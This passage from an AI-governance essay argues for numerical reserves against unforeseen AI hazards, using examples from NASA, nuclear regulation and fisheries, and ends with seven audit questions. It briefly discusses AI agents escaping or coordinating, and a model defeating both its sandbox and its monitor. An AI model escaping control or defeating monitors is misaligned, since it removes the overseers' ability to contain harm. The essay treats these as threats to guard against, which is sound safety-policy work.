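Whether this is a new hazard depends on what the original estimate included. If the developer had already listed escape, it would be an underestimated hazard. Under the rules proposed earlier for checking old threat lists, coordination would be unlisted if nobody following the list would have had a reason to test for it. If the list included cooperation between agents but analysts thought it unlikely, the whole error would be an underestimate. Few published frameworks include risks from interactions between agents, so many developers who relied on one could have missed coordination.

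A regulator may have to divide the added risk between the reserve and a developer's existing allocation. Suppose the incident raises the developer's estimated risk of catastrophe by 1.5 in a million a year, of which 0.5 comes from agents being better at escaping individually and 1 from coordination. The regulator could require the developer to offset the 0.5 within its own allocation, and could charge the other 1 to the reserve until someone finds a way to reduce it.

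AI developers have no such reserve, so incidents like those behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in August 2026 don't use up any stated allowance. A developer can still pause training, add controls or shelve a release after an incident. These responses may reduce the risk more than charging the hazard to a reserve would, but without a total risk target there is no agreed level of risk at which the developer should resume.

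### Who decides when developers share a target

The decision is harder if several developers share one target. Suppose three developers have allocations of 2, 2 and 1 in a million, with 5 in a million in reserve. The first discovers the coordination problem, and the other two run similar groups of agents. If the hazard adds 1 in a million at each company, covering it takes 3 in a million from the reserve and leaves 2. Charging all 3 to the first developer would punish it for finding a problem that its competitors also had.

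Developers should not decide for themselves whether a hazard was unforeseen or underestimated. If unforeseen hazards are charged to the shared reserve and underestimated ones to the responsible developer's own allocation, that developer has a reason to call every incident unforeseen, and its competitors have a reason to blame its carelessness.

The fishery is a partial model, in which technical staff estimate the need, the council recommends how to share the fish, and NMFS can close a fleet without another vote. For AI, independent reviewers could estimate the added risk and decide whether the hazard was on the list, using rules written before any incident. The government would choose how to divide the added risk, because that is a judgement about fairness and acceptable risk. Until it decided, the affected activity would stay stopped at every developer with the same problem, except those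 that could show their safeguards already prevented the problem.

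## Judging whether a numerical reserve is warranted

Rules for using and refilling a reserve are worth writing only if a number for unknown hazards is meaningful. Many people doubt that it can be, because nobody can describe the hazards it covers.

### The case for a number

Setting a risk target without a reserve treats the unknown risk as zero. Benjamin and colleagues made this point about spacecraft and reactors, and added that decision makers may then believe a system meets its safety limit when it doesn't. NASA's safety panel asked for its "healthy margin" for similar reasons.

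A poor number is also easier to correct than no number. If a regulator publishes a reserve of 20%, a critic can ask where it came from and show that past surprises were larger. Collman and colleagues consider the objection that outsiders would attack any figure an AI developer published, and reply that inviting such criticism is part of the reason to publish one.

Numerical limits also affect how engineers work. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) doubt that anyone can prove that a new spacecraft meets an ambitious risk target. They still favour targets, partly because engineers learn from a stricter one that their analysis has to be more rigorous. A reserve has the same effect because it lowers the limit for listed hazards.

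### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A more general reason to distrust small risk estimates comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion is really giving the chance on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. The full calculation has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

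Suppose an expert argues that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000, then the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1 in a million, a thousand times the expert's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that the argument was flawed than that it was sound.

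The second part stays the same whatever the expert's estimate, so its importance depends on how small that estimate is:

| Expert's estimate | Estimate after allowing for a flaw | K | Reserve fraction r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | about 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 | 50% |
| 10 in a million | 11 in a million | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million | 1 | 0% |

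The guess that an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed is probably not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also estimate from hospital studies that about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. Neither figure measures errors in risk analysis, but careful experts make serious mistakes there too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

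The other guess, how often a flawed safety argument means real danger, is much harder to support because nobody has a good way to estimate it. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, put the yearly risk of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion. The accelerator had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected figure was even lower, below 1 in a trillion, so a flawed argument doesn't always mean danger.

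Ord and colleagues answer several objections to their argument. Extra uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of 1 in a billion can fall by at most 1 in a billion and can rise by much more. Their argument could be wrong, but even a 10% chance that it is right would raise the estimate from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. This reply is a problem for a reserve, because unknown hazards have no described mechanism either, and a developer could claim that delaying AI also has unknown dangers. But an AI system that can act on thousands of computers has a general capacity for harm that a pencil lacks, so the unknown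 dangers of proceeding and of delaying don't simply cancel out.

A second, independent argument reduces the extra risk. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both fail only once in a million cases, and the extra risk in the example falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. Physicists used two arguments in a similar way for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, and that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

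*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point about flawed arguments to the courts. It reports that one of those physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge who heard that figure would learn more by asking how likely the underlying physics was to be wrong.

### The case against a number

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Unknown AI hazards seem to involve uncertainty, because no set of past cases clearly resembles them. An unknown mechanism can also cause a far larger error than NASA's highest multiplier of 10 would cover. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age, without allowing for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

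This is a good reason to distrust a precise reserve but a weaker reason to have none, since a reserve of zero also needs support from past cases. The risk researcher Terje Aven recommends judging the strength of the knowledge behind a probability as well as the probability itself. A regulator could do the same by publishing a range for K and explaining how weak the evidence is.

People can also choose K to get the result they want. Suppose a developer's listed risk is 3 in a million and the limit is 10 in a million. The developer can cite Ord's guess about unforeseen risks, which gives a K of 1.25, and pass easily. A critic can cite NASA's 5 and fail the same system. Youngblood and Dezfuli describe a similar pressure on the listed estimate, because modellers tend to stop working once the answer looks good enough. When US nuclear plants had to examine their own vulnerabilities, the rules set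 no official target for core damage, but most plants reported figures comfortably below the one they thought regulators had in mind. The plants may just have been safe. The remedy is to have someone outside the project set K before anyone sees the listed estimate.

A stated reserve could also make people complacent. Managers may stop looking for new hazards because the table already has an entry for them, or they may treat an unused reserve as spare capacity, as happened with the rockfish buffer. But managers who see no entry can be just as complacent, and there seems to be no good evidence on which mistake is more common.

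The most troubling objection is that a realistically sized reserve might use up the whole target. Suppose the safety argument for AI has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, and the yearly chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The product is 10 in a million, which equals the hypothetical government's limit and leaves nothing for listed threat models. Ord and colleagues reached a similar result for the Large Hadron Collider. Even if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and only 1 in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable, and they saw no basis for assuming that it was.

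Dropping the reserve in such a case would hide the problem without making anyone safer. The result means nobody has yet shown that the activity meets its target. But the result also depends on two guesses, and a regulator who banned the activity because of it would have to defend both.

### What the disagreement depends on

One disagreement is whether NASA's multipliers apply to AI. Youngblood and Dezfuli warn that failure rates are not "constants of nature", because a low rate reflects the standards applied to the equipment. The same caution applies to K. The best test would be AI's record of surprises, but that record is still too small to support many conclusions.

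A second disagreement is about whether unknown risk falls when known risk does. Benjamin and colleagues expect it to fall if the safety measures are broad. Youngblood and Dezfuli are less optimistic, because some unknown risks may be inherent in a system and every modification can introduce new ways to fail. In the flawed-argument calculation, the extra risk doesn't fall unless someone improves the argument or limits the damage from a flaw.

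If a fix lowers the listed risk but not the unlisted risk, a regulator who multiplies the new listed risk by the same K will underestimate the total, as in the example of the capsule's new valve. It would be safer to give the estimate of unlisted risk a minimum that narrow fixes can't lower.

The number may also make no difference to the decision. Youngblood and Dezfuli describe a method in which analysts use a whole set of probability distributions that fit what they know, instead of picking one. If every distribution leads to the same decision, nobody needs to know which is right. The methods for estimating an AI reserve gave values of K from about 1.04 to 10, so the same test is easy to apply to a limit of 10 in a million:

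| Listed risk (in a million) | Total if K is 1.04 | Total if K is 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 5 | Within the limit for every K |
| 3 | 3.1 | 30 | Depends on K |
| 12 | 12.5 | 120 | Over the limit for every K |

The size of the reserve affects the result only if the listed risk is between 1 and 9.6 in a million. Below that range, the system passes regardless of the reserve, and above it, the developer has to reduce the listed risk first. The superforecasters' estimate would put AI in the bottom row.

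### Who has to prove what

People in AI policy often argue about whether an unknown hazard can justify stopping at all. In 2023, much of this debate was about responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which developers promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.

Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, supported these policies. He considered the risk at the time low enough for a company to continue if it had a good plan for detecting and reacting to growing danger. He welcomed criticism that focused on "concrete ways in which they fail to manage risk". That request is reasonable for known hazards, but critics cannot describe a concrete failure to manage a hazard that nobody has identified.

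*Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* puts the burden of proof on developers, because in risk management "we don't know" counts as a failure. Its reply to people who want critics to prove the danger is that there is already plenty of evidence. That reply works for dangers people have begun to see, but much less well for those nobody has thought of.

In a discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*, a commenter warned that "Blank map is not blank territory", meaning that ignorance of a danger is not evidence of safety. The reply proposed requiring developers to show that they understand a model well enough to notice problems their other tests would miss. Another commenter thought it could be dangerous to expect concrete criteria for ending a pause in AI development before researchers were ready to give them. A numerical reserve has the same problem if people settle on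 a made-up 20% and stop a discussion that should have continued.

Neither side's rule works by itself. Requiring critics to describe the hazard excludes unknown hazards, and requiring developers to prove that there are none would block anything new, however safe. Someone in the same debate suggested leaving some known problems unpublished, because safeguards deserve more confidence if they also handle problems their designers hadn't heard of. If a developer's safeguards stopped 8 of 10 withheld attacks, that would be some evidence about how they would handle unknown ones, although attacks that testers can imagine may be easier to stop.

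A reserve is a compromise between the two rules. The developer doesn't have to stop merely because something unforeseen might go wrong, but it has to keep the risk from the hazards it has listed well below the limit, even if critics haven't described what the unforeseen hazard might be.

### Protections that work without an estimate

A reserve lowers the risk allowed from listed hazards so that the total stays acceptable if there is an unlisted hazard, but it doesn't prevent accidents from that unlisted hazard. Other protections can prevent or limit the harm without requiring an estimate of the unknown risk.

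The best-developed alternative to a numerical reserve is defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection. A historical review by the NRC found that one reason people give for using it is to compensate for omissions in risk analyses.

Sorensen and colleagues explain two ways of deciding how many layers of protection a reactor needs, in a paper attached to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter of advice to the NRC. Structuralists ask what would happen if a given barrier failed. They require a containment building and an emergency plan even if an accident seems very unlikely. Rationalists calculate the risk first and then add protection to make up for what the calculation may have missed. On the rationalist view, a reactor with a low enough calculated risk might need no containment.

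Structuralists have the better approach to unknown hazards, because a containment can hold back radioactive material whatever damaged the core. Aviation's single-failure rule has the same advantage. But under structuralist rules, significant accident sequences went undiscovered until analysts calculated the risk of whole plants. Sorensen and colleagues therefore propose structuralist rules for the main lines of defence and rationalist ones for the details. Smoke is one such detail, but fire risk assessments at the time ignored its effects, so regulators would require barriers against it without trying to calculate their benefit.

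Neither approach shows when there are enough layers. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had held up sensible changes, and that concerns about it had delayed rules for digital control systems. People can therefore misuse barriers, as well as numbers, to get the result they want. Layers can also fail together. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* says the Fukushima accident raised doubts about how effective the layers were. For AI, an isolated test environment and an automated monitor may amount to a single layer if the same model can defeat both.

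Releasing a model to only 1% of its intended users greatly reduces any harm that grows with use, such as fraud, but does little to limit the harm from a single copy that escapes. Christiano suggests that governments could limit how fast the effective computing power used to train leading models grows, partly to reduce the risk of surprises. Smaller steps between models give people more time to notice a new hazard before the next model makes it worse. They also delay the benefits, and a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to one with weaker rules.

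Monitoring helps if the hazard gives some warning. Since nobody can remove unknown hazards in advance, Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend learning from experience as quickly as possible. Engineers would describe normal behaviour beforehand and investigate everything outside it, including oddities that don't look like near misses. They would then revise the safety case and prevent the anomaly from recurring or limit its effects. Both Shuttle accidents followed anomalies whose danger NASA had failed to recognise, so observing anomalies is not enough. Someone also needs the authority to stop the system before its operators fully understand the problem. Christiano expects clearer signs of dangerous capabilities before an AI catastrophe. If he is wrong, even a monitor with that authority may act too late.

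A regulator could also use the reserve only as a consistency check. Reviewers would divide the limit by the listed risk to find the largest K at which the plan still meets the limit, then judge whether the analysts could plausibly have missed so little. The regulator would not need to set an official percentage, but nobody would have to act on the result either, so the check suits cases where barriers and monitoring already provide most of the protection.

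If money is short, barriers and monitoring should usually be funded before work on a more precise reserve, because they can reduce actual harm. A numerical reserve is most useful when a regulator has to decide whether to approve a system and the listed risk is close enough to the limit for K to affect the decision.

### Auditing a claimed reserve

An auditor can test a claimed reserve with seven questions:

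1. **What is the percentage a percentage of?** Convert it to a share of the total target, then work out the largest K it covers.
2. **Who chose it, and when?** A figure chosen by the developer after seeing the listed estimate deserves little trust.
3. **Which past surprises support it?** Check whether they came from unlisted hazards or from listed ones that people had underestimated.
4. **Does the listed estimate include every known danger?** If it leaves some out, add them before applying any multiplier.
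5. **What if the safety argument is flawed?** Multiply the chance of a flaw by the chance of disaster given a flaw. If the result is larger than the reserve, the reserve is too small.
6. **Would a different K change the decision?** Try the lowest and highest defensible values. If both give the same answer, more work on the number is probably wasted.
7. **What would limit the harm if the reserve were too small?** If the developer can't name a barrier or a person with the power to stop the system, the reserve is only an entry in a table.
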